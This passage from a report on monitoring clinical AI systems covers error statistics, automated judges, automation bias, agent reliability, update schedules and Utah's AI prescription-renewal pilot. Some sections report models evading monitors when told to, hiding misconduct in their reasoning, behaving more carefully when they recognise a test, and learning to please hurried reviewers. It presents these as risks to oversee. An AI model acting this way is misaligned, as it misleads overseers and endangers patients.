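Estimating the error rate from a random sample is no easier. By the 3/*n* rule, a hospital would need 30,000 reviews that find no serious errors, or 5,000 hours of reviewing, to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 reviews before the change and as many after it, by the same formula that gave 2,300 for a doubling from 1% to 2%. No hospital could rely on random review to detect a doubling in errors this rare. Hospitals would have to look for more common warning signs, such as minor errors of the same kind, and investigate individual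 serious errors closely.

### Can better judges make up the difference?

Judges are language models too, so they should improve along with the models they grade. But to keep the same share of flags correct, their false-flag rate has to fall about as fast as the error rate. In the example, serious errors became ten times rarer, so the judge's specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.5% to keep 1.6% of flags correct. Even then, clinicians would have about 10,200 flags to read each year, twice as many as with the old model, because the total number of errors doubled.

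It's also hard to prove that a new judge is better. Wu and colleagues gave an automated judge lists of actions, along with specialists' ratings of them, and used it to match models' advice with those actions. Its agreement with physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.804, slightly above the 0.784 between physicians. When they used other models for the final check, kappa was 0.816 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.801 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once a judge agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other, it's hard to tell from their labels whether the next judge is better.

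Without such a guide, judges may barely agree with each other. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research by Nasser in which each language model scored consistently, but different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A hospital that switched judges could therefore see its average score jump without any improvement in the outputs. *No-Harm-Jury* favours a panel of different models, citing evidence that panels outperform a single large judge.

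Some evidence also supports choosing a judge from a different developer. Wu and colleagues had models review and revise advice from themselves and from other models. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a model reviewed another model's work instead of its own, but the strength of the final reviewer mattered more. Some combinations made the advice worse, so a hospital can't assume that a second model will help.

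A much better judge could still be worth having because it could read all 2 million outputs, which no team of clinicians could do. With 99.95% specificity, it would raise only about 1,000 false flags. But to confirm that specificity, the hospital's clinicians would have to check at least 6,000 sound outputs without finding a false flag.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

In many workflows, a clinician who reads the output before acting on it is the last safeguard. Automation bias is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military that attributes this bias to how people divide their attention. The paper adds that language models make the problem worse because their fluent explanations sound credible.

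Chanda and colleagues measured how an AI search assistant called CORA affected the answers of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The most informative cases are the 48 in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%. Their choice depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's sources supported its answer.

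| CORA was wrong and the physician was right | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support CORA | 25 | 23 (92%) |

This result is worrying for products that present citations as a safeguard. But the numbers are small, and the physicians themselves decided whether a source was supportive, so those already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. Physicians also answered each question before they saw CORA's answer. In a hospital they often see the draft first, so they have no answer of their own to defend.

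*AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some explanations contained errors.

In a pathology experiment, experts who changed their answers to agree with AI introduced mistakes more often than they corrected them. They estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 560 assessments with AI, the experts changed their answer to agree with it 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the resulting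 estimates less accurate. The 38 reversals are 7% of all 560 assessments, but that total includes assessments where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, experts therefore gave in to it more than 7% of the time.

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy can make this problem worse, because people trust a system that is usually right and stop looking for its mistakes. Most of the severe errors in their study were omissions, which are especially easy to miss because an incomplete answer can look complete. The argument is plausible, but these experiments didn't vary the model's accuracy to test whether clinicians became less careful. Physicians in Wu and colleagues' study also ignored good advice more often than one would expect from the argument.

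The better clinicians are at catching a model's errors now, the more likely complacency is to cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000 outputs and clinicians catch 80% of these errors. Then errors get past them in 2 in 10,000 outputs. If a new model makes a serious error in only 1 in 10,000 outputs, fewer errors get through even if clinicians stop checking altogether. But if clinicians caught 95% of the old model's errors, only 0.5 in 10,000 outputs had an error that got past them, and that rate would double if they stopped checking the new model.

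The total number of errors is less reassuring because use has grown. Clinicians caught 80% of the old model's 100 errors a year, so they missed 20. If they catch only 20% of the new model's 200 errors, they will miss 160.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

Clinicians may also become less able to recognise an error, even when they're paying attention. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

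Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The cause is much less certain. The study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Critics pointed out that the centres performed many more colonoscopies after AI arrived, and tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill built up over years. They may instead have become less attentive because they expected the software to point things out, and that effect might fade quickly once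 they worked without it.

The study covered one visual task, and its findings may not apply to checking a discharge summary or a treatment plan. Kellogg and colleagues list loss of skill among the reasons people may miss a language model's errors, but offer no data on it. If clinicians do lose skill, they would catch fewer errors in daily work. The same clinicians also label the cases that hospitals use to validate their judges, so the judges' measured accuracy would become less trustworthy.

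### More tasks and a shrinking share of tested use

A model that can do more tasks needs broader monitoring, even if it's better at every task it did before, because each new ability adds tasks that nobody has tested.

Suppose a hospital tested the tasks that make up 90% of a model's use. The model makes a serious error in 1 in 10,000 outputs on those tasks and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, so the overall rate is 1.9 in 10,000. Then the model learns to read images and draft orders, and the tested tasks shrink to 60% of its use. The overall rate rises to 4.6 in 10,000, although the model hasn't got worse at any task. At 2 million outputs a year, it would make 920 serious errors, 800 of them in untested tasks.

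A simple remedy is to review more outputs from untested tasks. Reviewing equal numbers of outputs from tested and untested tasks would find more errors than a random sample, in which 60% would come from the safer, tested tasks. This requires logs that show what people use the model for.

A better model may also be better at untested tasks. The strong correlations between specialties in *LiveMedBench* give this some support, and the rate of 1 in 1,000 in the example could be too pessimistic. But someone has to check the new tasks to find out. The NOHARM cases, for instance, came from outpatient requests and contained only text, and Wu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to patients in hospital.

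Tests can also leave out harder cases. Cortico excluded patients for whom the right decision wasn't clear from the information given. In an audit, the reference reviewers judged 27.0% of models' answers unsafe on excluded cases and 14.8% on included cases. Excluding these cases makes the scoring fairer, but doctors and patients still face them in practice.

Standard medical benchmarks also contain too few questions from patients, according to research cited in *No-Harm-Jury*. The paper also cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. A model that becomes good enough for the public to use as a first source of advice will receive more of these questions, and patients are less able than doctors to notice a wrong answer.

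### More steps without a person

An agentic system might find a patient's latest results, compare them with a guideline, draft an order, book a follow-up and write to the patient. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *r*ⁿ. With 99% reliability per step and 20 steps:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one run in five contains a mistake, though each step looks very reliable.

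| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

A tenfold reduction in errors per step makes a 20-step job much safer. But if the hospital then gives the system 200-step jobs, the chance of finishing a job without an error falls back to 82%, about what it was for 20 steps before the improvement. This is similar to the problem with growing use, except that the errors build up within one patient's care.

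Steps are rarely independent in practice. With a 1% error rate at each of 20 steps, the share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps those with unusually confusing charts, and 80% if no run has more than one error.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes how an AI agent's misjudgement can also become part of its later actions, evaluation and planning. Suppose an agent opens the chart of another patient with the same name at step two. It could then carry out the remaining 18 steps perfectly and write a letter that matches the wrong chart. A judge that compared the letter with that chart would find no error. To catch the mistake, the judge would have to check the chart against the patient's identity in the original request.

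A system that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than the simple formula suggests. If a check after each step repairs 90% of errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing a 20-step run with no unrepaired errors rises from 82% to 98%. This works when the system gets independent feedback, such as an error message from the record software, and can still undo what it did, as when it rewrites a draft. It can't undo a dose that a patient has already received. Monitoring therefore needs to happen before irreversible actions, since a monthly review of finished runs would come too late to prevent harm from them.

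OpenAI's tests of its models in simulated offices suggest that newer systems make fewer harmful mistakes when they act alone. The tests used email, web browsing and similar software, with ambiguous instructions designed to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the models were told when to stop and ask for approval, the figures fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. These rates can't be applied to a hospital because the tests were deliberately difficult and didn't involve medicine.

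Despite this improvement, OpenAI increased its monitoring, and now runs automated monitors for harmful behaviour wherever outside customers use Astra with software tools. It did so partly because Astra can attack computer systems, an ability that few hospital tasks involve. Astra was also harder to monitor in some respects. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. This gives hospitals another reason to check what an agent actually ordered, sent or changed.

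As agents take on longer jobs, people will probably see less of each job. Wu and colleagues describe clinicians shifting from reviewing every output to overseeing and auditing the system. They argue that reviewing every case isn't sustainable when AI produces many recommendations. If they're right, software will have to do many of the checks that a clinician now does while reading, and the hospital will need to monitor those checks too.

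### Tests that stop being informative

As models improve, the tests that could justify lighter monitoring become less useful. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum achievable that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI says the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", a level at which differences in score may reflect random variation more than ability. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 on it, GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3, while on HealthBench Consensus, another version, all three scored between 95.5 and 95.6. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, where the gaps between models are still wide. Even a new test can be run incorrectly. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after release because it had set up the original evaluations wrongly.

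Rare errors become hard to measure long before a test is saturated. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, which is a lot for a test that specialists helped to build. A model with a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about one serious error on it, and a model ten times safer would most likely make none. The first model has about a one in three chance of making none as well, so a hospital couldn't tell from a perfect result which of the two it had. The tasks are also variations on only 100 cases, so they provide less information than 1,100 separate patients would.

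A high score can also come from memorising the answers. To see how this would affect scores, Wu and colleagues gave one model the published NOHARM cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the 70% kept private. None of the models in the main study showed this pattern. Keeping some cases private is therefore a good defence against memorisation, but it doesn't make rare errors easier to measure.

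Capable models can also sometimes recognise that they're being tested. A test case may be tidier than a real chart, use an obviously invented patient or ask for an answer in an unusual format. If a model is more careful when it notices such clues, its test results will make it look safer than it is in daily use. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits of its tests of Astra's behaviour, and tracks how often the model considers, in its written reasoning, how people will grade or monitor it. Those tests weren't specifically medical, and nobody has established how much the problem affects current models' medical scores.

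More realistic tests can reduce the difference. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work, and a hospital could do something similar with a silent trial on real requests. Once the model is in use, nothing marks ordinary sessions as tests, so samples from them can show whether the model is as careful with real patients as it was in the tests. These samples come too late to protect the patients in those sessions.

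## How should monitoring change when the model or its use changes?

After a year of monitoring, a hospital knows how one model performed inside one product, on that year's tasks and patients. When any of these changes, some of the evidence stops applying, and the hospital has to decide how much to collect again. Collecting all of it again after every change would use up its clinicians' time, but continuing the same monitoring could leave a new fault in place for months.

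### Events that should trigger new tests

How much to retest depends on which outputs the change could have affected.

| Event | Test again | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All high-risk tasks, a sample of the rest, and any judge that runs on the same model | Logins, data access and other software that the update does not touch |
| Edited prompt | Every task that uses the prompt | Tasks with their own prompts |
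| New or edited source document | Questions that draw on it | Tasks that never search the documents |
| New task | That task, from the beginning | Existing tasks, if their prompts and data stay the same |
| New patient group | Existing tasks, on that group's cases | Results for other groups |
| More independence | Whole runs, actions the system cannot undo, and the rules for stopping | The wording of outputs, if the model is the same |
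| An alarm | The suspected part, and the method of measurement | Tasks that share no part with the one that raised the alarm |

A new model version needs the widest test because an update can alter any answer. The hospital can save some work by running stored cases through both versions. If the output is a billing code or a yes-or-no answer, clinicians need to read only the cases where the versions disagree, perhaps 60 out of 1,000. Their review shows whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, but not how many mistakes both versions make. The comparison works less well for free text.

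How much testing a prompt edit needs depends on where the edit applies. Duke's instruction to copy doses word for word at first applied only to discharge summaries, so only that task needed new tests. Once it applied to every user, the whole product needed them.

Giving a model more independence can increase harm even if the model itself doesn't change. If clinicians catch 80% of its serious errors and the hospital then stops having them review its output, five times as many of those errors reach patients, an increase that testing the model alone would not reveal.

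An alarm differs from the other events because nobody yet knows what changed. Staff should first check the measurement, for example by re-scoring the fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. They should then review more outputs from tasks that share the suspected part.

Some changes to an AI system are easy to overlook. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) count a redesigned interface and new user training among the ways a deployed system can change. Ten prompt edits that each seemed too minor to test may also add up to a different product, so a hospital should run the full test after a set number of edits or a set time, whichever comes first.

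These triggers are a proposal, and there is little evidence for choosing between them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 empirical studies and reports on how clinical AI performs after development, and few of them monitored live systems. It also found that monitoring was easier to act on when institutions linked it to a way of correcting problems. Each trigger should therefore specify a person and an action as well as a test.

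### How hospitals review doctors

US hospitals already vary how closely they monitor clinicians. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues compare AI monitoring to this practice but do not work through the comparison step by step.

Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) begins when a hospital gives a clinician a new privilege, meaning permission to do a particular kind of work, such as colonoscopy.

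1. The department decides in advance how many cases to review, what to look for and who will do it.
2. A colleague watches the clinician work, reads charts or talks to other staff.
3. The hospital ends the review, extends it or restricts the privilege.

Ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE) follows. The department regularly collects figures for every clinician, such as complication rates, and looks for unusual results. A worrying figure or a serious complaint leads to another focused review, which covers only the work in doubt. An experienced surgeon who wants to start using a surgical robot has a focused review of the robotic operations and continues other operations as usual.

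A hospital could treat a new task for a model in much the same way, reviewing that task closely and the rest more lightly. The comparison with a surgeon no longer holds when a vendor replaces the model. A surgeon's past results help predict how later operations will go because the same person performs them. A new model may keep the old one's name, but it doesn't inherit the old one's record. If the hospital reviews it only once a year, the vendor may retire it before its first review.

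A fault in a model can also affect patients on the same day at every clinic that uses it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. But a hospital can test a model on a thousand old cases without putting anyone at risk, which it can't do with a surgeon.

### How factories decide how much to inspect

In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects some of the goods in a batch to decide whether to accept the whole batch. In one common plan for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items, the inspector checks 125 and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The US military standard MIL-STD-105, which later civilian standards drew on, also has rules for switching between three levels of inspection.

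| Level | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | With a new series of batches | When results meet the rule for one of the other levels |
| Tightened | Two of five consecutive batches fail | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Reduced | Ten consecutive batches pass and production is steady | One batch fails or production becomes irregular |

Under tightened inspection in this plan, the inspector still checks 125 items but allows only two defects. Moving from normal to tightened inspection lowers a batch's chance of passing from 96% to 87% if 1% of its items are defective, and from 26% to 12% if 4% are. If too many batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting goods until the supplier fixes the problem. Reduced inspection uses a sample of 50 items.

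These rules would appeal to a hospital because it would agree on them before seeing the results, so nobody could explain away a bad month. But they assume that one steady process makes all the batches. Ten good batches justify a smaller sample because the eleventh will probably resemble them, and a vendor's update removes that reason. A hospital that waited for two failed batches before tightening inspection would be relying on the old model's record to judge an untested one. The rule about irregular production is more useful here, and a hospital could go further by moving straight to tightened inspection after every update.

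Factories can also inspect a batch before anyone uses it, while hospitals usually review a model's output after a clinician has read it and perhaps acted on it.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 outputs after each update, then 100 a month as long as it finds no serious errors. If each output takes ten minutes to review, clinicians spend about 167 hours on the first stage and about 17 hours in each later month.

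By the 3/*n* rule, if *n* reviews find no serious errors, the serious error rate is probably below 3/*n*. That limit is 0.3% after the first 1,000 reviews, but about 3% after a single month of 100. If reviews continue at 100 a month for a year and still find no serious errors, the limit falls to about 0.25%, provided nothing changed during the year. If the vendor replaced the model after six months without announcing it, only 600 of the 1,200 reviews apply to the current version, and the limit for that version is about 0.5%.

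The monthly reviews are mainly useful for noticing a large deterioration.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of finding at least one in 1 month | In 3 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 59% | 97% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A single serious error doesn't prove that the model has got worse, because even at a steady rate of 0.1% the hospital should expect to find about one a year. It could investigate each error but return to 1,000 reviews only if at least two months out of five contain a serious error, as in the factory rule. That would happen in about 7% of five-month periods at an error rate of 0.1%, and in about 94% at a rate of 1%.

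But that rule is slow. Suppose the tool produces 10,000 outputs a month and an unannounced update raises its serious error rate to 1%, or 100 errors a month. The hospital would need about three months on average to find errors in two separate months, and by then the tool would have made around 300. Reacting to the first error found would be faster. If staff read each month's 100 sampled outputs at the end of the month, they would find the first error after the tool had made about 160 on average. Spreading the same number of reviews evenly over the month would reduce that to about 100.

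Software that runs a fixed set of cases every night could detect the new model within a day, by which time three or four serious errors would have occurred. The hospital would then know to start its 1,000 reviews, though the nightly runs might not show whether the new answers are worse. The runs would also take some computing and produce some false alarms, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

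Based on these numbers, periodic checks seem to be enough for a hospital that controls its own copy of the model, or whose vendor announces updates, as long as other changes, such as an ageing population, are slow. They also seem to be enough for a small clinic that produces 200 outputs a month, where the same bad update would cause only two serious errors a month. Continuous checks are more useful when a change can arrive without warning, many people use the tool, or an error can do harm before the next review.

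The schedule also gets expensive if updates are frequent. Assume that the 1,000 reviews take up the first month after each update.

| Updates | Reviews a year | Clinician hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2,100 | 350 |
| Every three months | 4,800 | 800 |
| Every month | 12,000 | 2,000 |

With monthly updates, the hospital never reaches the stage that requires less review, so it needs about one full-time clinician just for reviews. It could accept a weaker limit after minor updates or ask the vendor to release fewer minor updates.

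### Utah's plan for withdrawing physician review

Utah has published a plan to reduce human review of a medical AI system in stages. The state's agreement with Doctronic allows the company's AI health assistant to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the assistant can renew 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

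A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with electronic prescription records and asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to prescribe anything new, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

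Utah officials and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025 that sets out three phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The last column below uses the 3/*n* rule, counting one renewal per patient.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Limit on the serious error rate if they find none |
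|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but no thresholds for passing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must show consistent safety in one phase before starting the next. Without a threshold agreed in advance, the state and the company could disagree about what counts as consistent.

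The first phase is also small for such a long list of drugs, averaging 1.3 patients per drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter test, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases. If the company reviewed 100 of 1,000 cases and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, ten times the figure in the signed plan.

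The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. The published results come from that phase, when a physician had to approve every renewal, so they can't show what happens without that check.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure favors the AI because, in the procedure described, a second physician could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have noticed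 a problem.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of its clinical referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version. A retuned system would approve borderline cases that used to go to a physician, so those cases should go back to full review. The agreement provides for regular updates, but it defines its phases by number of patients and has no rule for returning to an earlier phase after a change.

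About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page adds that the company rated disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers found ways someone might abuse the system, and the state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. State officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. They had also begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list, a good example of a correction that leaves the rest of a product running.

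Doctors' groups objected to the plan itself. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, according to TechTarget. The American College of Physicians also opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still checking every case. That addressed the immediate concern but doesn't settle whether the second and third phases would be safe. Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

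### Updating a model while it is in use

All these schedules depend on a model staying the same long enough to be reviewed. In the usual approach, which Rosenthal and colleagues call linear, developers train a model, freeze it, deploy it and then monitor it. They propose dynamic deployment instead, in which training continues while the model is used and monitored. For example, a tool that drafts notes could learn from clinicians' corrections each week while the hospital tracks results such as the time physicians spend on each note. The system could adapt by changing the model's weights, rewriting its prompts, adding filters or switching to another vendor's model.

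They argue that language models and the people who use them keep changing, so even a "frozen" model is not completely fixed in practice. They also argue that a hospital doesn't need to separate the effects of each part if it measures results for the whole system, such as patient outcomes. Those measurements are enough to detect a decline, but to fix it, the hospital still has to know which part to change.

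Rosenthal and colleagues use the adaptive clinical trial as their precedent. For decades, cancer researchers have used one such design, the continual reassessment method, to find a safe dose. A statistical model estimates the risk of severe side effects at each dose, and the researchers update it after each patient or small group and use it to choose the next dose. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this uses all the data and avoids giving anyone a treatment already known to be inferior.

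The comparison has a weakness. Such a trial changes only the dose, within a range chosen in advance, whereas an update to a language model can change any of its answers, including those nobody meant to change.

Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version. If a hospital reviews 100 outputs a month and the model is updated weekly, each version gets about 25 reviews. Even if those reviews find no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 11% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Combining versions gives a larger sample, but the result is an average across versions that are mostly no longer in use. Suppose a tool prevents ten serious errors a month for ten months, and then a bad update makes it cause 30 a month for two months. A year-long trial would show a net 40 errors prevented, even though the version in use at the end is harmful.

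A measure can also become less useful once the tool learns from it. If the tool learns from drafts that clinicians accept without edits, it may learn to write drafts that look right to a hurried reader. The acceptance rate would then rise whether or not the drafts became more accurate. The hospital would need a measure that the tool never learns from, such as clinicians' review of a random sample of drafts.

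Updates also raise ethical problems. Patients may agree to care with one version of the model but receive it with another. The first patients after each update bear most of the risk, while later patients get most of the benefit. Small groups of patients provide little feedback, so the system could improve on average while getting worse for them. An ethics committee could approve limits on what may change and a rule for stopping, but it couldn't examine every version in advance.

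Rosenthal and colleagues present no trial of their proposal. They acknowledge that patient outcomes are expensive to collect and that vendors often don't let hospitals alter a model's weights. They consider note writing a good candidate, but think the risks may outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act with no person involved. By that standard, Utah's third phase would be poorly suited to continual learning, since most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. Doctronic nevertheless plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training.

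## Which safeguards protect many tasks at once?

Reviewing outputs can reveal problems only in the tasks that someone samples. Staff keep finding new uses for a generalist model, so a hospital also needs safeguards for tasks that no one has listed or tested yet. It can route all model use through a single access point, keep a register of that use, lock the model to a specific version, and filter requests and answers. It can also limit what the product is allowed to do, refer uncertain cases to a clinician, and plan how to run the service with the model switched off. Agentic systems need further controls because they take actions as well as produce text.

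### A register and a single access point

A register lists every AI product in use, with its model version, owner, users, and the data and software it can access. A hospital can supplement the register with a gateway, a server that every request to a model has to pass through. The gateway logs each request with the product's name and version, then forwards it to the model. If a vendor reports a fault in a model, staff can look up which products use it and block them all at the gateway.

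The gateway works without anyone knowing what the requests are about, so covering the hundredth use costs little more than covering the first. But if the gateway breaks down, every product behind it stops. Its logs also collect sensitive patient information from the whole hospital, a privacy risk that Kellogg and colleagues say grows with the amount of monitoring.

A register misses any use that bypasses the gateway, such as a doctor typing a question into a chatbot on her own phone. Many hospital doctors already use outside tools, and blocking those sites on hospital computers might move more of the use to phones. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding staff who report workflows they have built privately, and helping them build those workflows into the record software. They have no data on whether this works, but unlike a ban, it gives staff a reason to report what they use.

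### Fixed versions and rollback

To keep a version fixed, a hospital has to store the prompt, retrieval settings and filters along with the name of the model snapshot. Rollback means returning to the last stored combination that passed its tests. Restoring the old model but keeping the new prompt would create an untested combination.

A newer model can handle risky medical requests less safely than the one it replaces. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 high-risk requests that sounded medically plausible but called for refusal, caution or redirection to safe care, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe content in about two answers (0.2%), compared with about 45 (4.1%) for the later GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may well be better at ordinary clinical work, but a hospital that switched to it automatically from GPT-5.3 would have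 been using a less cautious model without knowing it.

Hospitals need vendors' cooperation to keep a model version fixed. An FDA discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, published in August 2026, raises the problem of suppliers changing their models. National Law Review advises manufacturers to make sure their contracts provide for timely notice and access to safety information. A hospital could ask for the same, plus a period when the old and new versions are both available so that it can compare them.

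A fixed model's medical knowledge goes out of date, and the vendor will eventually retire the model. Rolling back to an earlier version also can't undo harm already done. If a faulty version sent 200 letters to patients, someone still has to find and correct them.

### Input and output filters

An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before anyone sees it. Some filters apply simple rules, such as a list of banned drugs, and others use a second AI model. A filter can miss a harmful request or block a legitimate one.

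Li and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are filters of the second kind. The models prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and they often failed to offer safe help. This matters in medicine because a bare refusal wastes time. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, and needs to be told to call a poison centre immediately.

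A separate filter is still useful because changes to a model can weaken its own refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content in 1.6% of cases, but UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine, did so in 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model did so in 4.8%, so fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken refusals this much. A hospital should test refusals again after any fine-tuning.

False refusals, like an automated judge's false flags, can easily outnumber correct ones when few requests are harmful. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of legitimate ones, and 50 of the year's 100,000 requests are harmful. It would block about 48 harmful requests and 1,999 legitimate ones. Pharmacists and emergency doctors would be wrongly blocked more often than other staff, because they have good reasons to ask every day about drug interactions, poisoning and overdose, the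 subjects on which GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable. A hospital could use a looser filter for those staff, since it knows who has logged in.

People can sometimes get past a filter by rewording a request, so filters reduce misuse but don't eliminate it. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that filters built on a second model can also share the first model's mistakes.

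### Limits on scope

In Utah's prescription pilot, Doctronic's AI agent may renew only the drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Ordinary software can check a drug's name against the list, so this scope limit needn't depend on the AI's judgement. If a developer instead wrote the limit into the prompt, it would hold only as long as the model followed the instruction.

Scope limits can leave people without help. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, if the agent can't identify a patient or read the label in the photograph, it is meant to apologise and give an email address for technical support. This avoids sending the wrong drug, but a patient with two tablets left may need a doctor.

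The limits can also loosen over time. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a product without the scrutiny it got at first. Utah's agreement requires written approval for changes to the company's plan. This clause creates a record of each expansion but doesn't set a test that an expansion has to pass.

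An open chat window is much harder to limit, because software can't reliably tell whether a question is "about this patient's care" the way it can check whether a drug is on a list of 192.

### Referral when the model is uncertain

A hospital could have a model report its confidence in each answer and send the less certain answers to a clinician. The hospital wouldn't have to list the model's tasks, but this safeguard works only if the model reports lower confidence when its answers are more likely to be wrong.

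Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE):

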